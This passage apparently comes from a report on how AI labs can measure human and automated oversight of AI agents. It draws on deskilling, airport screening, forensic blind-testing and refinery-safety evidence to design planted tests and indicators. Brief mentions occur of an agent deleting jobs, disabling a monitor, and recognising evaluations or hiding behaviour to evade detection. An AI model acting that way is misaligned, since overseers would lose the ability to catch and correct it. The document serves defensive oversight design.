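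The best-known measurement of such a loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting polyps in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre, during which doctors got used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

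Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The cause is less certain. The centres performed almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have been less thorough, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The centres with the highest rates at the start fell the most, which could be regression to the mean. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also raises the possibility of seasonal variation. Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years of experience to lose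 a skill. They may have kept it but paid less attention on the days without AI.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had the AI and in 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant after adjustment.

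Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the decline could come from a temporary habit that disappears when doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a decline, because its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

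A lab needs to measure its reviewers' performance before it introduces a review tool. If it compares assisted and unassisted reviewers only afterward, it could credit the tool for offsetting a decline that the tool itself caused. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced. Afterward, they found them in 25.3% of patients when they used AI and 22.4% when they didn't.

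### Telling the causes apart

Each cause calls for a different remedy, so a lab that finds careless approvals should vary one condition at a time:

| Cause | Comparison | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Similar problems early and late in a shift | Detection falls late and recovers after a break |
| Overload | Same reviewers with half the queue | Detection rises at once |
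| Automation bias | Similar cases with the AI's verdict shown and hidden | A wrong verdict makes reviewers do worse than no verdict |
| Loss of skill | Unaided work now and before the tool arrived | Detection is lower even with rest and plenty of time |

These comparisons need cases with known answers, and reviewers may miss problems simply because they are rare, a difficulty that airport screeners know well.

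Labs can also look for inattention in routine records of review times, which takes less effort. Both experience and inattention shorten reviews, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time rises with the complexity of what the agent is doing. If it doesn't, experience is a poor explanation, because even an expert needs longer to review a 200-line script than a request to list files. Very fast approvals are also evidence of inattention, since someone who approves that script in two seconds has not read it.

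The override rate, the share of the AI's suggestions that people reject, has the same weakness as the approval rate, since it falls both when reviewers defer more to the AI and when the AI improves. It becomes useful once the lab knows which suggestions were wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* divided 67 changed judgements into 29 good changes and 38 bad ones, which showed something about the experts' dependence on the AI that the total alone could not.

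To get that split, a lab needs to record the reviewer's opinion before the reviewer sees the AI's. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes in both directions. This is probably the best routine measure of automation bias. It is too slow for every command, but a lab could use it on a random sample of cases, hiding the monitor's verdict and the agent's explanation until the reviewer has made a first decision. Committing to an answer first may reduce the bias, so reviewers could look more independent in the sample than they usually are.

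Measuring people's performance without AI is the only direct test for loss of skill, and it needs a lot of data. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they would need about 1,400 colonoscopies per phase to detect a change of five percentage points. Few labs have enough reviewers to detect a change that small, but labs could detect a large one with fewer cases, particularly if they choose cases that contain many problems.

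### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's proposals

Many AI products tell users to check the output but give them little help doing so. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and the organisations that use agents to give the mental demands of oversight as much importance as the agent's capabilities.

Developers would have the agent slow users down at important decisions, perhaps by asking them to record their own view before seeing its recommendation, or to state what assumption their approval rests on. Elsewhere, developers would reduce interruptions by letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and present it as one batch. Automated checks would handle anything that does not need judgement. This approach fits Anthropic's data, in which users engaged with whole plans far more than with single commands.

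Organisations would schedule breaks for reviewers, rotate them between tasks and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They would choose reviewers who know the subject and do not benefit from an approval, and drop productivity targets that penalise careful checking. Reviewers who missed planted errors might take a break or get more training. Organisations would also test the agents, for example by asking them to summarise a deliberately deleted file to see whether they admit that they can't.

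Mitchell and colleagues also worry about a feedback loop, because developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train and evaluate agents. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident plan that is easy to skim. Training on that approval produces more such plans, so the next user has less reason to look closely. The researchers present this as a risk, not an observation. A lab could test for it by checking whether an agent's explanations become more confident and easier to skim as its reviewers tire.

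Tracking how long employees take to review an AI agent's actions, and how often they disagree with it, is workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the data to judge their performance. Reviewers who know the company counts rejections can reject a few harmless commands to look attentive. Users may also dislike systems that make them think harder.

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The Norwegian trial gives the objection some support, and so do Anthropic's experienced users if they really have learned when to intervene. Some of the evidence against it is indirect,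 such as developers' self-reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing.

Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The researchers partly agree, but point out that people need attention and skill to use an explanation, and that a wrong explanation can mislead them. Better tools also can't make up for shifts that are too long or reviewers who don't know the subject.

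The last objection is that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, and that models trained on people's preferences inherit those people's weaknesses. Their reply is strongest where a developer trains directly on user approval, and weaker where training uses other evidence of whether the agent did the right thing.

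The classifier in Anthropic's automatic mode outperformed human approval on routine commands, and better breaks and training seem unlikely to close a gap between 14% and 89%. But people still make some decisions. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Bainbridge's argument applies to these users, who now see the difficult commands without regular practice on the ordinary ones. A lab that adopts such a system could keep sending reviewers a small random sample of commands, without the classifier's verdict, to give them practice and check whether they can still do the job.

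## Planted tests of reviewers in airport screening and forensic laboratories

An AI lab that wants to find out whether its reviewers are tired, overloaded or too trusting needs cases whose right answers it already knows. US airports began slipping such cases into baggage screeners' work around 2000, and a forensic laboratory in Houston has slipped them into its analysts' work since 2015. Their experience shows what planted tests can measure and how they go wrong.

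### Weapons that exist only on the screen

Threat image projection (TIP) is software that runs on airport X-ray machines. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration wanted the software to both keep screeners alert and record their responses.

The software takes a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb and merges it at a random position into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns at once whether the software put it there. If so, the weapon disappears from the image and the screener checks the bag again, since it could still contain a real one. If not, staff search the bag. A screener who misses a planted weapon gets a message saying so. Airports typically plant weapons in between 1% and 4% of bag images.

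The main result is each screener's hit rate, the share of planted weapons they detect. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise them for their scores.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether screeners' TIP hit rates predict how well they detect real prohibited items. They compared about 1.2 million TIP results from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years with 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to get real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners with higher TIP hit rates caught more of these items, and an increase of one standard deviation in the hit rate was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

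The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstate how many real weapons screeners would catch. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests and a higher share of the TIP images. An earlier study cited by Buser and colleagues found that screeners considered about a third of the planted images unrealistic.

TIP also measures only part of the job, since it can't test a pat-down or a hand search. At this airport it couldn't measure false alarms either, because screeners also reject bags for liquids and laptops, and the system recorded only the total number of rejections. Without a false alarm rate, a screener who rejected every bag would get a perfect score. Another version of TIP avoids this problem by showing complete stored images of bags, some of which contain no weapon.

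Over the four years, the average hit rate rose to around 90%, and the test began to saturate. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. To reach the usual minimum of 0.7, a screener had to see 93 planted images in the first half-year and 189 in the last.

The data could not show whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the pictures. Each of the airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 images, with four views of every weapon, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The average screener saw 345 planted images every six months, enough to see the same weapon several times.

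### Covert tests with real objects

In 2015, ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures* reported that testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got past airport screening in 67 of 70 attempts. Officials confirmed the figures to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. One tester set off a metal detector, but the officer who patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back.

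An airport with excellent X-ray screeners could still do badly on a covert test, because screening can fail at steps that TIP doesn't test, as it did in that pat-down. The department's inspector general, John Roth, told senators that the failures involved technology and procedures as well as human error, according to 50SKYSHADES's *Homeland Security lambasts TSA for layers of security simply missing*.

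Covert tests are also harder than TIP, because covert testers hide weapons while TIP places them at random. Digital Journal recounts that after an earlier failure, at Newark in 2013, the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), John Pistole, called the testers "super terrorists" because they knew exactly what the equipment could detect and what procedures the officers followed.

In the European covert tests, the odds of catching the hardest items were about an eighth of the odds of catching the easiest. At that ratio, screeners who caught 90% of the easiest items would catch about 52% of the hardest. The airport's quality team reviewed the difficulty ratings after it knew the outcomes, so hindsight may account for some of the gap.

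Pistole had a point if people took the failure rate as the chance that an ordinary passenger could smuggle in a gun. But real attackers may also study the procedures, and an officer should not have to be unusually good to find a package on someone's back.

With only 70 attempts, the true detection rate for tests like these could plausibly have been from 1% to 12%. That range is narrow enough to show a severe problem but too wide to track modest improvements. Covert tests also provide little data on individual screeners, since even the European airport ran only about two and a half per screener over four years. TIP provides far more data on each person.

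Buser and colleagues do not think TIP can replace covert tests. A screener who sees threats only through TIP may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it planted nothing in it. Frequent covert tests remind screeners that some threats are real objects.

Neither kind of test does much good unless someone acts on the results. Roth testified that, within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary results, the department's leadership ordered a plan to correct the problems. But covert tests in 2011 had also found significant vulnerabilities, and Roth (2016), in *Frustrated Travelers*, counted eight covert testing audits since 2004. The Council on Foreign Relations later criticised TSA's senior leaders for not checking whether local officials had made the changes that covert tests showed were needed. It argued that ignoring a test's results can be far worse than never running the test.

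### Why people miss rare targets

Real bombs are so rare that most screeners will never see one. In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for targets in pictures somewhat like those that baggage screeners see, and varied how often a target was present. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers suggested that people who keep correctly answering "nothing here" end each search sooner, until they stop before they would have found the target.

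Fleck and Mitroff questioned that explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They had 20 young adults each search 1,400 pictures of up to 18 objects for a tool. Half of the participants could reverse an answer by pressing a key during the next picture.

| Pictures that contained a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
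| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Participants used the key almost entirely to fix misses. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but had already given the habitual answer. Their participants took less than three seconds per picture, so the result may not apply to slower work. The researchers also called the link to baggage screening tenuous. Still, letting reviewers reopen the case they have just closed is an easy precaution.

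*Nature* published the 2005 experiment, and dozens of others followed. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one, but do not consistently become worse at telling targets from harmless objects. Researchers separate these two effects with a pair of measures:

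sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher criterion means the person is more reluctant to report a target.

The averages from Fleck and Mitroff's group without corrections fit this pattern closely. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the hit rate was 90% and the false alarm rate was 0.70%, giving a sensitivity of 3.7 and a criterion of 0.6. When only 2% contained a tool, the hit rate was 69% and the false alarm rate was 0.06%. Sensitivity was still 3.7, but the criterion was higher, at 1.4.

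A manager who saw only the hit rate fall from 90% to 69% might send everyone for retraining, even though their ability to recognise a tool had not changed. The manager would also need the false alarm rate to see that their ability was the same.

Caruso and colleagues may have overestimated the average shift. Smaller studies reported bigger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find the effect even in novices, possibly because the task was easy. Experience alone is unlikely to protect reviewers, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

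Feedback after every picture made people even more reluctant to report a target. Most of that feedback confirms that there was no target, which may strengthen people's expectation that they won't see one. TIP should cause less of this problem because it gives feedback on planted weapons and alarms, not on every harmless bag.

Showing people more targets can help them find rare ones. Wolfe and other colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a 2013 study of newly trained airport screeners. Searching one set of bags with many weapons improved their detection,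 and the benefit carried over to the next set, in which weapons were rare again.

The benefit of planting cases may not extend to every kind of weapon. Players of a phone game called Airport Scanner caught 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If an airport planted many guns and few bombs, its screeners could be alert and have an excellent average score but still miss bombs. Planting cases is also not always the best use of reviewers' time. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image.

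Planted cases can make reviewers more alert, so detection rates measured with them apply only to work that contains planted cases. A lab that planted problems in one team's queue could not assume that another team, with no planted problems in its queue, would catch as many. If the lab stopped planting problems to save time, reviewers might miss more real ones, and the lab would no longer have the planted cases to reveal the decline.

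### Mock cases in Houston

Forensic analysts usually know when they are taking a proficiency test, so they may be more careful than usual. These tests also don't cover the whole process, from the arrival of evidence to the final report, as *Preliminary Results from a Blind Testing Program in Firearms Examination* points out. The Houston Forensic Science Center, the city's crime laboratory, therefore also tests its analysts with mock cases that look like ordinary work.

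The quality division at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which is separate from the analysts who do the work, studies how evidence normally reaches each section. It then makes up a case to which it knows the answer and submits it by the same route. The programme started with toxicology in September 2015, then added firearms and illegal drugs (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015). By the end of 2016 it also covered DNA and fingerprints (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016).

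Some mock cases contain nothing to find. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes 317 blind cases, of which 89 had no alcohol and 228 had one of five concentrations. The lowest concentration was 0.08 g per 100 ml, the legal limit for drivers in Texas. These cases let the laboratory check for false positives and for errors near the legal limit, where a small difference matters most.

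Hund, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that the quality division submitted 973 mock cases from 2015 to 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised 51 as mock cases, or 5.7% of those completed. The count would miss any case that an analyst suspected was a mock but did not report.

To see how much recognition could inflate a score, suppose that reviewers recognise a share r of the planted cases and get all of those right. If their detection rate on the others is d, then:

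measured rate = r + (1 − r) × d

If reviewers recognised 5.7% of the planted cases, as they did in Houston, a measured rate of 90% would mean a true rate of 89.4%, a negligible difference. If they recognised a third of the cases, the true rate would be 85%. An AI model that recognises an evaluation can distort the result in the same way.

In 51 blind cases between December 2015 and June 2021, examiners in the firearms section reported 570 determinations, and the laboratory's staff rated none of them unsatisfactory. But among comparisons where the right answer was either a match or a non-match, examiners called 40.3% inconclusive, which the laboratory did not count as an error.

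An inconclusive answer can be correct if the marks on a bullet are too poor to compare. But if inconclusive answers never count as errors, an examiner who called everything inconclusive would have a clean record. An AI lab would face the same problem if its reviewers could mark a transcript "unclear", so it should report those answers separately instead of counting them as successes or failures.

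Finding no errors in 51 cases also leaves some doubt about the true error rate. If 5.7% of such cases led to an error, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 51. The 570 determinations reduce that doubt less than 570 independent ones would, because several came from the same case and often the same examiner.

The laboratory also introduced blind verification in firearms, in which a second examiner examines the evidence without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. This is like hiding an agent's explanation from a code reviewer. Blind verification uses real evidence, unlike a mock case, but both examiners can agree on a wrong answer.

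### How many planted cases a lab needs

Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted problems in one quarter and 40 of 50 in the next. The measured detection rate falls from 90% to 80%, but if the true rate were 85% in both quarters, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 24 percentage points to a rise of 4.

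The number of planted cases needed in each quarter is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true detection rates in the two quarters. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% risk of reporting a change when there was none.

| True fall in detection | Planted cases needed per quarter |
|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | about 680 |
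| 90% to 80% | about 200 |
| 90% to 70% | about 60 |

A lab that plants 50 cases per quarter and waits for a statistically significant drop would have only about a 29% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% between one quarter and the next. An alarm at every five-point drop would often go off by chance. The lab could plant more cases, or compare each quarter with a long record instead of with the previous quarter. If it knows from past tests that the normal rate is 90%, about 86 cases are enough to detect a fall to 80%.

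Houston's programme is far too small in some sections to track changes of this size. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026) lists goals of 13 blind cases a month in toxicology and one a month in firearms. At that pace, toxicology would need about 15 months to collect 200 cases, and firearms would need almost 17 years. The firearms tests can still be worthwhile, because even one wrong answer gives the laboratory a reason to investigate.

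Judging individuals takes even more data. Psychologists recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for scores that have consequences for a person, such as compulsory retraining. In the last half-year of the European airport study, reaching that level would have required 324 planted images per screener, and 82% of the screeners had seen fewer. A lab with only a few planted cases per reviewer should use them to judge the review process, and treat one person's misses as a reason to talk to that person.

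### Keeping the tests fair and realistic

Planted cases tend to become easier as reviewers learn their quirks. Buser and colleagues advise airports to watch the average hit rate and, as it approaches 90%, to replace the images that screeners nearly always catch. They also recommend checking for visual flaws that reveal an image as planted.

Replacing easy planted cases with harder ones lowers reviewers' scores even if the reviewers are as good as before, so a lab should calculate trends only from cases that it leaves unchanged. It would have to keep those cases out of training material and feedback, or reviewers would learn them.

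To make its tests harder to recognise, the Houston laboratory submits mock cases through the same route as real evidence. This takes more work than projecting a threat image onto an airport X-ray, but a mock case can expose mistakes in labelling and reporting as well as in analysis. Quality staff spend time preparing each case, and analysts spend time on it that they could spend on a real one.

Planted tests add little work for an airport screener. At the European airport, only 2.9% of bags had a planted weapon, and the extra work was a second look at those bags. If a reviewer spends an hour on each case, planted cases at the same rate would take up more than an hour of every 40-hour week.

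Secret tests can also damage trust, particularly if people lose pay or status for failing them. Screeners at the European airport knew that TIP was monitoring them, and the quality team discussed the result of each covert test with the people involved. Houston told the public about its programme from the start and presented it as a way to find problems in its processes as well as to test its analysts. An AI lab can likewise tell reviewers that some cases are planted, without saying which ones. Penalties would give reviewers a reason to look for signs of a planted case instead of signs of a problem.

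### Planted cases for AI monitors and code reviewers

An AI lab has to choose where a planted case enters the process. To measure end-to-end detection, it can put a fake incident in the agents' traffic, much as Houston's forensic lab sends mock evidence through its normal intake. It can also put a case straight into a reviewer's queue, as TIP does when it shows an airport screener an image of a weapon. This tests only the reviewer, so the result helps explain a change in the end-to-end detection rate.

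Suppose a team reviews 500 flagged transcripts a week. If the lab made planted cases 3% of that queue, about the same rate as at the European airport, it would collect 195 results in a 13-week quarter, about enough to detect a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 80%. The lab could also plant harmless transcripts that look suspicious, to find out whether a change in the detection rate comes from the reviewers' skill or from their threshold for reporting a problem.

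Automated monitors are easier to test, since a lab can run thousands of known cases through one without taking up anyone's time. A monitor that judges each transcript separately has no memory of earlier harmless ones, so there is no obvious reason for it to miss problems because they are rare, as people do. The people who review its flags may also be less prone to this effect if a large share of those flags are real. Code reviewers are more prone to it because serious defects are rare in the changes they read.

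Planting a defect in code is riskier than putting a picture of a gun on a screen, because someone could merge the defect. TIP removes the image as soon as the screener responds, then requires a second look at the bag. An equivalent system for code would automatically block any change with a planted defect from being merged, then remove the defect and require a fresh review of the rest. The block has to work even if every reviewer approves the change, because the test is meant to detect such approvals.

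Defects that staff invent may be easier to spot than those an agent would produce, just as projected weapons were easier to catch than real ones. A lab can check this by occasionally asking outsiders to get a problem past its reviewers by any method, then comparing how often reviewers catch the outsiders' cases and the lab's own planted ones. If reviewers catch 90% of the lab's cases and 40% of the outsiders', the lab should add the outsiders' successful methods to its next planted set.

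## Reassuring indicators before two industrial failures: Texas City and Davis-Besse

Planted tests take effort, so most organisations judge their safety mainly by numbers they collect anyway. In July 2004, managers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City reported the site's lowest injury rate ever. Eight months later, part of the refinery exploded. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor. For nearly two years, the regulator had given the plant only green ratings, the best of four colours. At both sites, other records had been getting worse for years.

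### An overfilled tower

On 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Shortly after 1 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet, and a separate high-level alarm had failed to go off. The liquid overflowed, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a vent stack. Its vapour ignited, probably from an idling pickup truck. The explosion killed 15 people in and around temporary office trailers and injured 180.

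The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board held 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) blamed budget cuts, worn-out equipment, tired operators and weak leadership as well as poor measurement. Better indicators alone might therefore not have prevented the explosion, but they might have made it harder for executives to decide not to intervene.

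The refinery already had data on the immediate hazard. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the tower's level gauge in more than three quarters of start-ups, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. The control computers recorded this, but operators didn't report it and managers didn't check the records. There had also been eight earlier incidents involving the unit's vent system. BP investigated two of them as safety incidents, and three did not appear in any of its databases.

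### What the injury rate left out

BP's main safety measure was the recordable injury rate, which can be written as:

rate = recordable injuries and illnesses × 200,000 / hours worked

The 200,000 hours represent 100 full-time employees working for a year. Most recordable injuries come from simple accidents such as falls. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, and it depends on different work, such as replacing corroded pipes. A pipe that is slowly wearing through adds nothing to the injury count until it fails. BP also counted a death the same as any other injury.

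Managers presented the "best ever" rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business during his visit in July 2004. Between 2002 and 2004, however, the yearly number of times that hazardous material escaped from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 to 607. By chance alone, two yearly counts of that size would rarely differ by more than about 60. Better reporting seems unlikely to explain even part of the increase, because staff were not reporting all incidents for fear of the consequences, according to the refinery's safety plan for 2005.

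The Texas City refinery's process safety group tracked equipment inspections, relief valve tests and overdue safety actions. By the time of the explosion, none of these affected bonuses. Costs made up 50% of the bonus formula and safety 10%, and for 2003–2004 the only safety measure in it was the injury rate. Staff closed 95% of process safety actions in 2002 and 79% in 2004. The process safety manager said the decline followed the removal of the closure rate from the bonus formula in 2003.

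Safety reports also omitted bad news as they moved up the company. Staff combined the refineries' reports into a summary for BP's chief executive. The 2004 summary described "real advancements" in safety and left out Texas City's three major accidents and three deaths that year. BP's vice president for safety in refining said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not because injury rates were improving. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

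Workers were much less reassured. In late 2004, consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, and reported an exceptional fear of catastrophic accidents. Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts". This survey was more informative than Anthropic's poll about Opus 4.6, probably because workers were describing conditions they saw every day instead of making a forecast. The refinery's leaders accepted the findings in early 2005, but the explosion happened before they had changed much.

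At the CSB's request, BP set up a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, found significant process safety problems at all five. According to Izundu, the panel concluded that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety. BP paid for the panel, but *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* called the panel's work independent and credible.

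The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator, also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. A refinery with few injuries and many leaks was therefore less likely to get the inspection it needed.

An AI lab could make a similar mistake with the share of harmful user requests that its models refuse. That number is easy to collect and worth improving, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the lab would notice one of its own agents disabling a monitor.

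### Two kinds of indicator for each safeguard

In 2006, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published a method for choosing better indicators. The method came out of the investigation of accidents at BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, which happened before the one at Texas City. The Grangemouth investigators had warned that injury rates were a poor guide to the risk of a major accident, but BP did not apply that lesson in Texas.

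HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006) calls the method "dual assurance". A company lists the accidents it fears and the safeguards against each. For every important safeguard, it defines success and sets a lagging indicator that counts failures to achieve it. It then picks out the tasks that keep the safeguard working and sets one or two leading indicators to check that people are doing them properly.

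HSE gives the example of a site with 160 chemical storage tanks. One safeguard is inspection and maintenance, which succeeds if there are no unexpected leaks from failed hoses, valves, pipes or tanks. The lagging indicator is the number of such leaks. The two leading indicators are the share of safety-critical equipment that performs to specification when tested and the share of repairs finished on time.

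HSE preferred test results to the more common measure, the share of inspections completed on schedule, because test results are closer to the desired outcome. A company can inspect every valve on time and find half of them broken. For AI labs, this is a reason to report how many planted problems a monitor catches ahead of how many transcripts it reads. HSE also rejected a count of fires caused by faulty electrical equipment, because such fires should be so rare that the number would rarely change.

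Each leading indicator needs a tolerance, the point at which senior managers must hear about a problem. HSE wants the management team to set this tolerance, not the person responsible for the work. Otherwise, someone who is behind on repairs could decide how much delay is acceptable.

The two kinds of indicator can disagree, and HSE suggests what this is likely to mean:

| Leading indicators | Lagging indicator | Likely explanation, according to HSE |
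|---|---|---|
| Poor | Good | The leading indicators are too far removed from the critical control |
| Good | Poor | The safeguard does not work even when staff maintain it |

Accepting the explanation in the first row too quickly could be dangerous, because a safeguard that has decayed but not yet failed would produce the same pattern. If the decay caused one visible failure every two years on average, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 88% over the next three months and about 61% over the next year. A lab whose monitors miss more planted problems than before should not drop the test just because no real incident has followed.

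A lab applying the method to the monitor on its coding agents could define success as every serious violation reaching a person within an hour. The lagging indicator would be the number of violations that people discover in some other way, as when Anthropic's staff noticed that jobs were missing and learned that an agent had deleted them. One leading indicator would be the share of planted violations that reach a person in time. The lab's leadership, not the monitoring team, would decide how low that share could fall before someone had to restrict the agents.

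HSE also describes how to use traffic-light colours to combine indicators from many sites. Under one of its rules, a site turns red if any plant on it is red, and the company turns red if any site does. This rule would have made it harder for Texas City's accidents to disappear from BP's summary. But a large company would almost always be red. With 50 independent indicators that are each red 5% of the time, at least one would be red 92% of the time. Executives would need to see which indicators were red and for how long.

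### Do small releases predict large ones?

*Recommended Practice 754*, from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, sorts events and measures into four tiers. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, it first appeared in April 2010 and built on CCPS definitions from 2007. It is now in its third edition.

| Tier | What it covers | Who defines it | Intended use |
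|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with greater consequences | API | Public reporting |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | API | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve opening | Each company | Internal |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management, such as overdue inspections | Each company | Internal |

The tiers form a pyramid, with a few serious releases at the top and many small lapses at the bottom. According to AIChE's *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, less serious incidents happen before more serious ones, so a rise in the lower tiers might mean that a serious accident is close.

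This argument is not a test of the pyramid. Even if every major accident follows a rise in small releases, most rises may not lead to a major accident. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 refineries watched for one year, releases increase at 201, and one of those 201 has the group's only explosion. Rising releases preceded the explosion, but a refinery with rising releases had only a 0.5% chance of exploding. That is about five times the average risk, which justifies an inspection but probably not a shutdown.

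IChemE, the UK-based Institution of Chemical Engineers, warns that lagging measures do not necessarily predict a future loss of control and that leading measures are "also not predictive of the future". It still considers both vital for understanding the state of a plant. CCPS's training workshop *Process Safety Metrics* teaches companies to test each of their Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators for its "leading value", which suggests that being in those lower tiers does not guarantee it.

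Texas City fits the pyramid, since releases rose by half before the explosion. But people study Texas City because it exploded, so the case cannot show how often releases rise by half at a refinery and no explosion follows.

Disasters are too rare to test directly whether a warning sign predicts them. Suppose a sign doubles the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. By the formula used earlier for planted cases, detecting the difference would take about 23,500 site-years with the sign and as many without it. If 100 sites took part and half of them showed the sign at any given time, the study would last about 470 years. If the sign instead doubled the yearly chance of a moderately serious release from 10% to 20%, four years would be enough with the same sites.

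Companies can therefore check whether Tier 3 and Tier 4 measures predict the more common releases, but they have to assume that disasters have the same causes. BP's trust in injury rates depended on a similar assumption, which was wrong. The assumption is more plausible for releases, because a small leak and a large one can both start in the same corroded pipe. For AI labs, it is likely to hold for carelessness but less so for deliberate evasion, because a model hiding its behaviour might cause very few small incidents.

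The division between public and internal tiers also means that outsiders can see how many releases a company has had but not whether its safeguards are decaying. The committee that drafted the standard included three labour unions until they withdrew in August 2009, according to slides by Keim, who presented the standard for API.

### Green ratings over a corroding reactor

At Davis-Besse, the number that should have caused concern was on the regulator's list of indicators, but it stayed within the limit.

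The lid of the reactor vessel, called the head, was an 80-ton steel cap more than six inches thick. Vertical tubes passed through it into cooling water that contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Some tubes cracked and leaked, and the acid ate a roughly pineapple-sized hole through the steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water. The lining was not designed to do this, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

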